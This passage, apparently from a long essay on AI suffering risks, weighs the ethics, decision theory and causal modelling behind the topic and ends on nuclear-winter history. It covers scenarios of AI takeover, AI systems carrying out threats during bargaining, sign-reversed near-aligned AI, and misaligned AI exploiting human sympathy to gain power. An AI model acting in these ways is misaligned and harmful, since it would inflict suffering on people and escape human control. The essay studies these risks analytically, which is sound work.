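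Those who give suffering extra weight often appeal to extreme cases. Most people would refuse an hour of the worst torture in exchange for many hours of bliss, which suggests that no ordinary pleasure is as good as the worst pains are bad. They may add that the absence of happiness on an empty planet harms nobody, while torture harms someone.

People who weigh happiness and suffering equally reply that natural selection favored pain stronger than pleasure because an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while a single meal improves them only slightly. Future minds could be designed differently, with joys as intense as today's worst pains. They also note that most people want to go on living despite some chance of agony. A defender of the suffering-focused view can answer that natural selection would have produced this wish whether or not life was worth living. But it would also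 have produced the horror of pain, so the explanation weakens both intuitions. As for the empty planet, many people do think losing a happy future would be a tragedy even if nobody were left to mourn it.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how happy a mind can be, and research might narrow it, but the rest is moral. Baumann (2017) accepts in *S-risk FAQ* that the choice between s-risks and existential risks depends on how a person values suffering, happiness and the prospect of utopia. A strategist who expects a very good future and weighs suffering and happiness equally can therefore give s-risks low priority without making a mistake about AI.

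### When a large enough harm always wins

Expected value is a natural way to compare risks, but it gives strange results when probabilities are tiny. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ units of value has the same expected value as a certainty of 10²⁰ units (Lewis 2023, "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian"), but few people would treat the two alike.

Choosing policies by how much harm they prevent on average would favor the scenario with the most victims, however poor the evidence for it. Suppose one policy removes a 1 in 10 chance of a disaster that would harm ten billion people, which prevents 10⁹ cases of harm on average. Another removes a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of an s-risk that would harm 10⁴⁰ beings, which prevents 10²⁰ cases on average, a hundred billion times as many. If a critic then showed that the s-risk was a million times less likely than its advocates thought, the advocates could restore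 its full lead by describing a future with a million times as many victims.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a puzzle that Yudkowsky published in 2007. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's version, a stranger asks Pascal for 100 dollars and promises to pay him back an infinite amount tomorrow. If Pascal gives the promise any chance of being true, the expected gain exceeds the price. The objection also applies to work on extinction. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the stakes are so large that even a tiny reduction in the probability of catastrophe could be very valuable. A critic can't dismiss s-risks for relying on astronomical numbers and then defend extinction work with the same numbers, unless the difference in probability justifies treating the two differently.

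One solution is to treat very small chances as zero, but thresholds of one in a million, one in a billion and one in a trillion all look arbitrary. Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. Suppose a planner ignores anything below one in a million, and an s-risk with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could happen in a thousand different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. A planner who considers the ways one at a time ignores them all, even though their combined probability is ten times the threshold. An advocate can also lump unrelated scenarios into one category until their combined probability exceeds the threshold.

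Another solution lowers the probability as the stakes rise. *Pascal's mugging*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, describes a rule that puts the chance that someone can affect 10ⁿ people at about 1 in 10ⁿ. More victims then add nothing to the expected value, because the probability falls by the same factor. This stops the mugger, who can invent any number he likes. It works less well against an argument that derives the number of possible victims from the energy of a star. It would also cancel most of the value of saving a vast and happy future, and anyone who followed it strictly would need almost impossibly strong evidence to accept that any decision was that important.

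A less drastic reply is to trust an estimate only as far as its evidence allows. *Pascal's mugging and abandoning credences*, another discussion on the forum, summarises a method from the charity evaluator GiveWell. It starts from a prior, meaning an expectation formed before looking at the particular case, about how much good projects usually do. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1, and a researcher's estimate X has an error variance of v. The best combined estimate is

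X / (1 + v).

An estimate of 10 with an error variance of 1 becomes 5, while an estimate of 1,000 with an error variance of a million becomes about 0.001. The larger estimate ends up with less influence because its evidence is so weak. However, this result depends on the prior being a bell curve. If a few projects do thousands of times more good than the rest, the prior should allow for them, and large estimates are then discounted less. Research can also reduce the error variance, so someone who accepts the method might still fund an initial investigation of s-risks while refusing to base policy on the current guesses.

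Other replies deny that the probabilities are small enough to cause the problem. Lewis argues that people routinely act on probabilities of about one in a million, as in aviation safety, voting and asteroid defence, without anyone thinking they are being mugged. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet by 2120 at about one in a million, according to Aird. Watching for them still seems reasonable to most people. According to the forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry, people sometimes misuse the term for any high-stakes argument, even when the probability isn't small.

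*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that the case for working on extinction risk doesn't rest on tiny probabilities. It reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity is to die out in the next decade, gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 per cent. None gave a figure like one in a sextillion and justified the work by the size of the future. But these estimates can't be carried over to s-risks, for which advocates rarely offer numbers. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the probability of an s-risk isn't negligible, citing the many ways one could come about, familiar causes of mass suffering, new technology and growing populations, though it says that nobody can calculate the probability precisely. A larger population makes it easier for a future to pass a fixed threshold of suffering, but that population could be mostly happy, so population growth gives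 little reason to expect a future worse than extinction.

The probability that matters to someone choosing a project is the chance that the project prevents the outcome, which is smaller still. In the previous section's break-even calculation, a year of work lowered the probability of an s-risk by 1 in 20,000, well above the level at which people buy insurance or vote. If the s-risk has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a year's work removes 1 per cent of it, the reduction is 1 in 10 million. Lewis's examples give less support for acting on a probability that small. So the objection from tiny probabilities fails against s-risk work on some plausible inputs and has real force on others, leaving aside whether the work might make things worse.

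### Vivid horrors and poor judgement

Even if the true probabilities are high enough to matter, people may not be able to keep them in mind while thinking about extreme suffering. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested how emotion changes the response to probability. They asked people to imagine facing some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. The median answer was $7 for a 1 per cent chance and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. People who instead faced losing $20 would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

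As the probability rose, the price of avoiding the loss of money rose eighteenfold, while the price of avoiding the shock rose by less than half. People seem to have reacted mainly to the thought of a shock once there was any chance of one. Similarly, with pleasant outcomes, people preferred the less emotional prize when it was certain, but the more emotional one when they had only a small chance of winning.

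The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied results like these to public policy in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argued that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. They then demand expensive protection against unlikely dangers, and governments that want their support provide it. Anyone who stands to gain from public alarm can exploit this by describing the worst case in detail. Sunstein thought officials should inform the public rather than simply act on its fears, though he accepted that fear is itself a harm a government may have reason to reduce.

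A person who has just read a description of endless torture might pay about the same to prevent it whether the chance was one in a hundred or one in a billion. If so, a vivid scenario would draw staff and money to s-risks without giving anyone a reason to think them likely.

The later paper *A shocking experiment (2007)* gave people choices between lotteries with real electric shocks. Participants misjudged probabilities, but their pattern of errors resembled the one that earlier studies had found for money. This suggests that people distort small chances of all kinds, and that pain may not be a special case. None of these experiments involved s-risks, or people whose job is to compare risks.

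Emotion can also make people underrate an s-risk. In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) distinguish valuing something by calculation, where the number affected matters, from valuing it by feeling, where the number matters much less. A person who judges by feeling may be nearly as upset by the single victim in Daniel's *Black Mirror* story as by a billion. The advocate's audience then worries too much about an unlikely scene and too little about its scale, and no one can say in general which error is bigger. Stating the probability and the number of victims together would help reduce both errors.

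A detailed story is easier to remember than a bare one, and it can also wrongly seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for both and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

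Estimates of s-risks are clearly open to the same mistake. A story about rival companies, incompatible bargaining standards and a carried-out threat may seem more likely than the bare statement that an AI system inflicts suffering in a conflict. However, the experiment doesn't show which group's estimates were further from the truth. The forecasters who considered only the suspension may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of a way it could happen. Spelling out a pathway can correct that oversight, provided the researcher then raises the estimate for the general event instead of giving the detailed story a higher probability than the event itself.

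### Credibility and attention

Critics also worry that discussing s-risks could damage the rest of AI safety. Researchers have to persuade officials, journalists and engineers to take a strange set of dangers seriously, and talk of digital minds in torment may make the whole field look less credible. The Center for Reducing Suffering itself concedes that some of the scenarios sound like science fiction.

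Nobody appears to have measured this effect. A simple, direct test would be to show officials or members of the public a case for AI safety with and without a passage on s-risks, and compare how much they trust it. The existing evidence is anecdotal. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, some people have used the argument that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of influencing the future outweighs everything else to dismiss all work on existential risk. Critics fear this kind of spillover, although this argument concerned the size of the future in general, not suffering. An older survey, which 80,000 Hours reports, found that over 30 per cent of Americans put the chance of human extinction within 50 years at under one in 10 million, so part of the audience was already sceptical of extinction before hearing about s-risks.

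A related worry concerns coalitions, since people cooperate more easily on AI safety when they don't have to agree much about ethics. A developer who enjoys meat and sees nothing wrong with farming animals on other planets might support work to keep AI under control, but lose interest after learning that some colleagues regard that future as a catastrophe. Advocates can avoid much of this by choosing projects that people with other values also want, such as preventing wars between AI systems. They might also gain allies among people who care about animals or cruelty and feel little attachment to humanity's long-term survival. No one knows how large either effect is.

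It is easier to judge how much attention this work takes from other problems, and at present the amount looks small. Fewer than 50 people worked explicitly on s-risks in 2022. In a 2026 listing of its archive, 80,000 Hours tagged 11 of its 484 items on world problems with the subject. Nine of the 11 were podcast episodes, several of them mainly about other topics. The people best suited to this work could often do valuable work on alignment instead, but the case for stopping it to protect the field's attention is weak while it takes up so little. The harm to credibility could be large even with so few researchers, since one widely shared horror story would reach far more people than their technical papers do. Critics therefore have more reason to object to vivid scenarios in public campaigns than to an engineer checking that a reward signal can't change sign.

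## Whether a causal model can tell which actions help

The break-even calculation for s-risk work depended on the work lowering the risk more often than it raised it. A causal model is supposed to give a reason to believe that. The analyst writes down how an outcome could happen, then works out which steps a proposed action would change, and in which direction.

### Building a pathway analysis

The analyst starts by stating the outcome precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. In the example of rival companies whose AI systems bargain with each other, the outcome might be that one system carries out a threat and causes more suffering than Earth has seen so far. The analyst then works backwards to the conditions this outcome would require and marks each as a decision or a chance event, because people can intervene most directly in decisions. The analyst then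 gives each condition a probability range, assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The ranges here are invented.

| Condition | Decision or chance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI systems control large resources and neither can overrule the other | Mostly chance | 20–60% |
| Their developers gave them incompatible standards of fair bargaining | Decision | 10–50% |
| One system is willing to make threats and carry them out | Decision, made during training | 5–40% |
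| A serious dispute arises and bargaining fails | Chance | 10–50% |
| The threatened act involves suffering on that scale | Mostly chance | 1–20% |

Multiplying the low ends gives one in a million, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.2 per cent, which is 12,000 times as much. The truth probably lies between them, but an analyst who is too pessimistic about one condition may well be too pessimistic about all five. This range is close to useless as an estimate of how likely the outcome is.

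A causal model is more useful for comparing actions. Suppose the companies could be persuaded to agree on a bargaining standard before they train anything, and that this would halve the probability of the second condition. The probability of the whole pathway would also halve, whether it started at 1.2 per cent or at one in a million. The analyst can therefore know what proportion of the danger the action removes without knowing how large the danger was.

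But an action rarely changes only one condition. To agree on a standard, the companies might have to show each other how their systems negotiate, and engineers could use what they learn to build systems that threaten more convincingly. If this made the third condition 1.5 times as likely, the pathway would still become less likely, because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If it made the condition 2.5 times as likely, the result would be 1.25, and the talks would have backfired by making the outcome a quarter more likely. An action backfires when it increases the risk it was meant to reduce, or increases a worse one. The talks could also affect other pathways that the analyst has not drawn.

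### When there are too many pathways

S-risks could arise from farming or dictatorship as well as from conflict between AI systems, and even ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations. Baumann's risk factors are appealing because they matter whichever route leads to an s-risk. He took the idea partly from disaster planning. Weak institutions, for example, don't cause any particular disaster, but they hinder the response when one strikes.

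To see how this works, suppose the chance of severe political polarisation is 40 per cent, and the chance of an s-risk is 2 per cent with it and 0.5 per cent without it (more invented numbers). The overall chance is

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 1.1%.

Lowering the chance of polarisation to 30 per cent reduces the total risk to 0.95 per cent, and the calculation doesn't require a list of pathways. But the estimates it uses, a 2 per cent risk with polarisation and 0.5 per cent without, have to come from thinking about pathways or from analogies with past atrocities. A doctor who says that exercise lowers the risk of disease can compare people who exercise with people who don't, but nobody has a sample of civilisations with and without polarisation.

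Ajantaival suggests turning risk factors into positive goals, or proxies, which are easier to measure and less discouraging to work on. These include promoting cooperation and concern for suffering, and guarding against malevolent people in power. He would rather keep many risk factors fairly low than eliminate one, because he expects the worst dangers when several occur together. If either of two factors alone gave a risk of 0.2 per cent and both together gave 2 per cent, removing one would cut the risk by nine tenths. He admits there is no consensus on the best proxies and warns against pursuing any proxy so hard that it stops tracking the real goal.

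### The near-miss argument

In an essay on near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik explains why promoting concern for suffering might not be as safe a proxy as it seems.

His extreme case is an AI built on human values with the sign reversed, which Yudkowsky's design principle is meant to prevent. If campaigners persuade humanity that insects matter, such an AI has a reason to torment insects too.

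In a milder case, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills space with creatures that have severe depression or anxiety. Concern for animals could also make this worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude calculation the computing power for one human mind could run 28 cows. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human, so by their standards a future full of miserable cows would be worse than one full of miserable people.

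Tomasik points out that people produce near misses too. In 2016, a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff was asked about a suspicious email and called it "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Either the correct word or gibberish would have protected the account, but leaving out two letters helped the hackers get in. In another of his examples, some Buddhists buy captive animals to free them, so hunters trap more animals to sell.

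The argument extends to AI alignment research. Near misses would be very unlikely if nobody did any, because no AI would be aimed anywhere near human values, and there would be none if the research succeeded completely. The risk must therefore peak somewhere in between. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, where a government collects nothing at a tax rate of 0 or 100 per cent. More alignment research raises the near-miss risk before the peak and lowers it afterwards, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

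The curve leaves out every other source of suffering. To judge the research as a whole, one has to add the outcomes together, as in this example with invented numbers.

| Kind of AI | Chance without the research | Chance with it | Chance that this kind causes a suffering catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly misaligned | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| Nearly aligned | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| Well aligned | 68% | 77% | 0.1% |

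Without the research, the total chance of a suffering catastrophe is

0.30 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% + 0.68 × 0.1% = 0.568%.

With it, the total is

0.20 × 1% + 0.03 × 10% + 0.77 × 0.1% = 0.577%.

So the research makes a suffering catastrophe slightly more likely, although it makes a badly misaligned AI much less likely. If the figure for a nearly aligned AI is 8 per cent instead of 10 and everything else stays the same, the total falls from 0.528 to 0.517 per cent, and the research helps.

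The research does more harm than good if the chance that a nearly aligned AI causes a catastrophe is above 9.1 per cent. Nobody knows this number well enough to tell 8 per cent from 10, and a plausible range might be 1 to 50 per cent. At 1 per cent, the research lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 0.388 to 0.307 per cent, while at 50 per cent it raises it from 1.368 to 1.777 per cent. The result also depends on the other inputs. If catastrophes caused by nearly aligned systems were 15 per cent worse than the rest, the research would do harm on average even at 8 per cent. If the research raised the chance of a nearly aligned AI to 2.5 per cent instead of 3, with the difference going to well-aligned AI, it would help even at 10 per cent.

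Most people could accept all of this and still support the research. In the version where it does harm, it raises the chance of a suffering catastrophe by about one in 11,000 and lowers the chance of a badly misaligned AI by one in ten. Only someone who considers a suffering catastrophe vastly worse than anything else a misaligned AI might do would refuse that trade. (Whether the researchers would be to blame for the increase is a separate matter.)

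The model is more helpful for deciding what to do next. Tomasik thinks that people worried about near misses should fund research on avoiding them instead of trying to change the amount of alignment research. If precautions could reduce the danger from a nearly aligned AI from 10 to 8 per cent, combining them with alignment research would lower the total from 0.568 to 0.517 per cent, even though alignment research alone does harm in this case.

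Tomasik himself isn't sure that nearly aligned systems are the most dangerous kind. An indifferent AI would simulate creatures in agony if the simulations were useful, while a nearly aligned one might have learned to avoid causing the worst forms of agony.

He also supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. People who oppose suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed AI would create as much suffering as it could. If the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, it would on average be better if nobody opposed suffering. He calls this calculation simplistic, and suspects that concern for suffering does good at least among people who might research such questions.

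The calculation seems weaker than the table because it compares a world with these values to one without them. Nearly every human moral view already treats torment as bad, so a reversed AI built on human values would pursue torment even if no one had campaigned about suffering. The worry applies better to writing a specific concern for suffering into an AI's goals, which is also the step Tomasik is least sure would help.

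### Consequences nobody has considered

In the near-miss example, the verdict depends on a difference of about a hundredth of a percentage point. An effect that the analyst never thought of could easily be larger. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to speed up AI to prevent other disasters, and would have no way to see what their calculation left out. Not having thought of some of an action's possible consequences is called unawareness, which differs from being unsure how likely the known consequences are.

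DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the problem is severe enough to leave no justified verdict either way. He begins with possibilities people can describe, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and adds a catch-all for everything else. Each description covers futures of very different value. The AI might turn everything within its reach into paperclips, or it might leave 1 per cent for humans. One set of weights gives the first outcome 80 per cent and the second 20 per cent, another reverses them, and he sees no good reason to prefer either. He therefore keeps every set of weights he can't rule out and calculates each action's expected value under each one. He counts one action as better than another only if its expected value is higher under every set.

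If it comes out ahead on some sets and behind on others, he concludes that the actions can't be ranked. This is different from a tie, because a small extra benefit would break a tie but wouldn't settle a comparison whose possible results lie far apart on both sides of zero.

His worked example is AI control, which means preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He guesses that working on it could change the chance that AI permanently takes over by −2 to +1 percentage points, and the chance of a lasting future run by fairly benevolent humans by −0.5 to +1 percentage points. The work might do harm by speeding up AI development, making companies complacent, or drawing people away from better projects.

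To see what such ranges do, give the benevolent future a value of +100, the AI takeover −50 and everything else 0. (These values are invented for illustration and are not DiGiovanni's.) In the best case the work is worth

0.02 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 = +2,

and in the worst case

−0.01 × 50 − 0.005 × 100 = −1.

DiGiovanni objects to going ahead on the basis of the midpoint, +0.5, as many people would, because that means choosing one set of weights, and the reason for keeping many sets was that nobody could justify choosing one.

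DiGiovanni admits that he made up his ranges. The result includes both positive and negative values largely because he allowed the effect on AI takeover to run from helpful to harmful, so anyone who thinks the harmful part of that range is unreasonable can reject the conclusion. He quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who don't think any reasonable set of beliefs would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100 on average. He thinks they underestimate how badly such efforts could turn out.

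DiGiovanni was more hopeful in his 2023 guide, where he thought that efforts to reduce s-risks might be predictable enough if they focused on near-term conditions that could become permanent. His 2025 example involves such conditions, and he still can't tell whether the net effect would be good or bad. His conclusion applies only to people who are trying to do what is best for all beings over the whole future. It doesn't affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty or loyalty.

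### What critics say

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out, because the effects people think of are a biased sample. People who like taking action may think more readily of reasons to act, and colleagues pick up ideas from the same conversations. Suppose someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds learns that misaligned AI systems could exploit human sympathy to gain power. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to decide whether this should make them more pessimistic about the effects they haven't yet discovered, or by how much.

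A critic can accept that the sample is biased and still ask why an unknown bias should change the estimate. If nobody can tell the direction of the bias, zero is a natural estimate to keep. DiGiovanni would say that having no reason to move the estimate doesn't justify setting it at exactly zero. Much of the disagreement is about whether a rational person must always have a definite estimate, which philosophers were debating long before anyone applied the question to AI.

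Vinding's reply, as summarised by Ajantaival, is more practical: uncertainty about outcomes doesn't imply equal uncertainty about strategies. In games, business and politics, nobody can foresee the result, but some strategies do reasonably well across many situations. A chess player who can't predict the twentieth move is still right to protect the king. But chess players learned this from a very large number of finished games, and nobody has yet seen how building superhuman AI turns out for even one civilisation. Vinding's reply works better for strategies whose benefits people have observed in many settings, such as keeping agreements, than for novel technical projects.

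Another response is to ask for examples. One otherwise sympathetic reader asked for a list of strange but plausible ways the world could be that would make obviously good actions backfire, and asked in particular how promoting wisdom, cooperation or knowledge could do so. DiGiovanni replied in fairly general terms that dangerous people can use knowledge too, and that methods that worked in ordinary human societies may not work once AI has transformed them. Examples matter here because nobody can check an argument that applies equally to every action.

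He had more to say about AI safety. *Quotes*, his compilation of recent remarks on backfire, includes an October 2025 interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Karnofsky describes alignment research that attracts interest, displaces another approach that would have worked, and then fails. He says that even successful research might give people a false sense of security, and that a safety researcher could do net harm just by annoying the wrong person.

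Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, describes a different mechanism in the same compilation. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to release an AI while it has problems they can see and understand. Solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. On this view, work on the most obvious safety problems could do more harm than good.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that having only a few AI companies may make it easier for them to coordinate and for governments to regulate them, but very few people would then control a very powerful technology. Her interviewer noted that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. Consider a hypothetical policy that cuts this chance by a tenth but adds one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad tyranny.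 It would reduce the total risk if the chance of losing control is 1 in 2, because it would remove five percentage points, but increase it if the chance is 1 in 1,000, because it would remove only a hundredth of a point.

These examples concern AI safety in general, though many would also apply to s-risk projects. They show that it is often hard to tell whether an action helps or harms. They are weaker evidence of unawareness because, as DiGiovanni says, nearly all of them were already known. An analyst can add a known mechanism to the model and argue about the size of its effect. Showing that unknown mechanisms matter as much would require a record of how often new considerations have reversed an earlier judgement.

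EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (17–23 August 2026), an essay competition that drew 76 entries, brought more technical criticism. (Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no idea whether an action's total effects are good or bad.) One argument was that even someone who accepts DiGiovanni's framework can rule out some actions. Suppose action A is worth +10 on one set of weights and −10 on another, B is worth −10 and +10, and C is worth −1 on both. No action beats another on both sets, so his rule doesn't rank them. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0 on both sets, which is better than C's −1, so there is a reason not to choose C. A judge liked the argument but doubted that it could give much guidance, since an action that is best on one set of weights may be terrible on another.

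Vinding, who shared second place, objected that a strong case for an action shouldn't count for nothing because it fails under a single set of weights, and he proposed degrees of support instead. One possible measure divides the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If one action is worth between 2 and 10 and another between 0 and 4, the first scores (6 − 2)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. A score of 1 would mean that the ranges only just touch. This fits how people usually talk about evidence, but it requires definite ends to the ranges, which are as hard to justify in this subject as the midpoint. The judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni, withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, and said that their minds had not changed much.

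A blunter reply is that people should continue with what looks best if the argument is wrong, and may as well continue if it is right, because then no alternative is better. This is a strong defence of continuing when no other value is at stake. It is less convincing when the project also costs money, requires secrecy or harms someone's health, because those are ordinary reasons against it and the only reason in favour is doubtful.

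### Strategic readiness

The Center on Long-Term Risk has made this problem a research area. In its plans for 2025, it called the area "strategic readiness" and defined it as understanding when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. The planned methods included scenario planning, modelling the effects of interventions, and "nearcasting", which means asking how events would go if powerful AI arrived in a world much like today's.

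The main public result is DiGiovanni's short memo *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025), which is based on a framework by Anni Leskelä. DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust if the case for it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, such as undiscovered ways it could backfire. An intervention has outcome robustness if the change it aims at would be good overall, and implementation robustness if it would actually bring about that change without causing other changes that outweigh it.

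The distinction helps explain what went wrong in the earlier examples. In the near-miss table, reducing the number of badly misaligned systems is a good target, and the research does reduce it, but it also produces more nearly aligned systems, which is a failure of implementation. A campaign that made an AI care about insects would hit its target, but the target itself would be dangerous because a reversed AI would have more victims. DiGiovanni warns that people often check one condition and forget the other. The memo gives an example of each kind of failure but none of an intervention that meets both conditions.

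The Center on Long-Term Risk reports doing more than this in its review of 2025. It says it developed decision tools for judging whether its own projects would reduce s-risks or make them worse. It also studied when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements, its proposal for making failed bargaining less harmful, might undermine them. But it says that "much of this research remains non-public" and has mainly supported its work on model personas and bargaining. For 2026, it planned to identify the conditions under which those two projects could safely go ahead, analyse how they might backfire, and watch for real-world signs that it was time to act. It hoped to hire one researcher to continue the work.

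Outsiders therefore can't tell how good the tools are. The centre may have good reasons for keeping them private, since a detailed account of how a safeguard could fail might help someone defeat it. But a general method for checking whether a project could backfire seems less sensitive than a description of a particular weakness, and it is also the part other researchers could most easily test. Awkwardly, the public memo's author has argued elsewhere that nobody can justify ranking interventions by their total effects. Either the centre's standard of robustness is less demanding than his, or the centre has found something he overlooked.

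### How to find out whether the models work

Analysts can check the early steps of a pathway long before the last one. In the conflict example, they could forecast whether leading companies will adopt a common bargaining standard by a certain date, or whether language models trained on constant-sum games will later accept a loss to hurt an opponent. Organisers could give the pathway model to a random half of the forecasters and only the background facts to the other half, then compare their accuracy. If the first group was more confident but no more accurate, the pathway model would be harmful.

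Someone can predict events well and still misjudge what an action will do, so accurate forecasts wouldn't be enough. A better test is to write down, before an experiment, which way a safeguard will change a system's behaviour and what side effects it will have. Inoculation prompting, the training method described earlier, would have been a good test case, because researchers discovered its side effects only by experiment. If someone had used a causal model to predict them, that would have been some reason to trust the model.

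Several teams could also, with little effort, analyse the same proposal without conferring. If half concluded that it would reduce s-risks and half that it would increase them, no single team's answer would be reliable enough to act on. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the teams would probably have read the same few authors.

Researchers could test DiGiovanni's argument about unawareness on old policies whose effects are now known. They could describe each policy as it looked at the time and ask analysts who don't know the result to predict whether it did more good than harm. They could also count how often a consideration discovered later reversed the original judgement, and measure how long the discovery took. If reversals were rare even for new technologies with few precedents, the argument would be much weaker. If they were common, and pathway models didn't help people anticipate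 them, planners would have good reason to prefer actions they can undo.

The most direct evidence would be a record of decisions. The Center on Long-Term Risk could report how many projects it has delayed, redesigned or dropped after a strategic readiness analysis, and give the general reason for each without revealing anything dangerous. If the analysis had never changed a decision, that would suggest the Center was using the models to justify choices it had already made. Even a good record would cover only the early steps, because nobody can check a forecast about the far future in time to use it. Analysts would still have to argue that a method that works on this year's language models will work on the systems that replace them.

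## What nuclear and climate researchers found when they modelled the worst case

Nobody has kept records that would show whether modelling s-risks improves decisions. But nuclear strategists and climate scientists have argued for decades about whether to study the worst cases in their fields, and enough time has passed to check some of their claims.

### Kahn's casualty tables

Herman Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he treated nuclear war as having many possible outcomes, all terrible but some much worse than others. One table ranged from 2 million American deaths and a year of economic recovery to 160 million deaths and a century of recovery. Kahn, who specialised in civil defence, then asked what the government could do before a war to reduce the deaths and shorten the recovery. According to Times Higher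 Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*, his nonchalant mentions of tens of millions of deaths upset the American public.

People who believe that any nuclear war would end everything have little reason to build shelters or to plan for stopping a war once it starts. In *Courtship Doctrine*, Nicoll recalls reading Kahn as a teenager during the Cold War, finding the prose painful but valuing the lesson that some bad outcomes are worse than others. S-risk researchers rely on the same idea when they distinguish a painless extinction from a future of mass suffering.

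James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in 1961 and called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* also quotes his charge of "bloodthirsty irrationality". Newman's underlying claim was that planners who get used to describing 20 million deaths as a tolerable result may become more willing to risk a war. Kahn asked *Scientific American* for space to reply. Its editor, Dennis Flanagan, refused and told him it would be more profitable to think about the thinkable.

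Kahn responded with a second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). In a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he wrote that nuclear war "may seem unthinkable, immoral, insane, hideous, or highly unlikely, but it is not impossible". He compared his critics to Victorians who let forced prostitution continue because they thought it too indecent to discuss. He also argued that most people pictured only a "spasm" war, in which each side fires everything at once. This matters because leaders who can't imagine a smaller war won't prepare to stop one.

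In a hostile review, *Closed System*, Shuttleworth objected that Kahn's low casualty figures depended on how much civil defence Kahn assumed. He wrote that a nuclear war on Earth would kill very few people if everyone moved to the moon first. The physicist Rudolf Peierls (1961), in *Agonising Misappraisal*, began by accepting Kahn's premise that people refuse to think about unpleasant facts, though his title suggests a low opinion of Kahn's conclusions. Critics of s-risk research can likewise believe the subject needs study and still think a particular model is bad.

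No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that doesn't settle the main dispute, because Kahn's admirers can credit clear planning and Newman's can credit horror at nuclear war. Kahn's casualty estimates also went untested, since the United States never built shelters on the scale he wanted. Later research did show, however, that he had left out something important.

### Nuclear winter

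In 1982, two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, were studying the aftermath of a nuclear war for the journal *Ambio* when they realised how much smoke the fires would make. The following year, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues reported in *Science* that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the land. The effect depends heavily on how high the soot rises. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that rain and settling remove particles from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but particles in the stratosphere can stay for years.

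Kahn's analysis, the most famous worst-case analysis of 1960, did not include this effect, which could overturn its main recommendation. A shelter stocked for a few weeks of fallout does little for people facing several years of failed harvests, and countries that stayed out of the war would starve too. More than twenty years passed before anyone identified the effect. The omission is an example of what DiGiovanni calls unawareness. Its discovery also counts in favour of worst-case research, because scientists found it while studying the worst case.

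The 1983 team simulated a single column of air, with no winds to carry warmth inland from the sea. They found that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model with oceans and weather and got much milder cooling, which they thought closer to autumn than winter. From 2007, models that reached higher into the atmosphere again produced severe cooling, because sunlight heats the soot and lifts it to heights where it stays for years. In *Nuclear Winter Update*, Schiff describes a 2019 study by Joshua Coupe and colleagues as a replay of the 1983 case with modern models. In that study, summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

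Coupe's team compared two climate models and found that they broadly agreed. Both models assumed 150 million tonnes of soot, so their agreement is evidence of how the atmosphere would respond to that much soot, but not of whether burning cities would produce it.

### Did it change policy?

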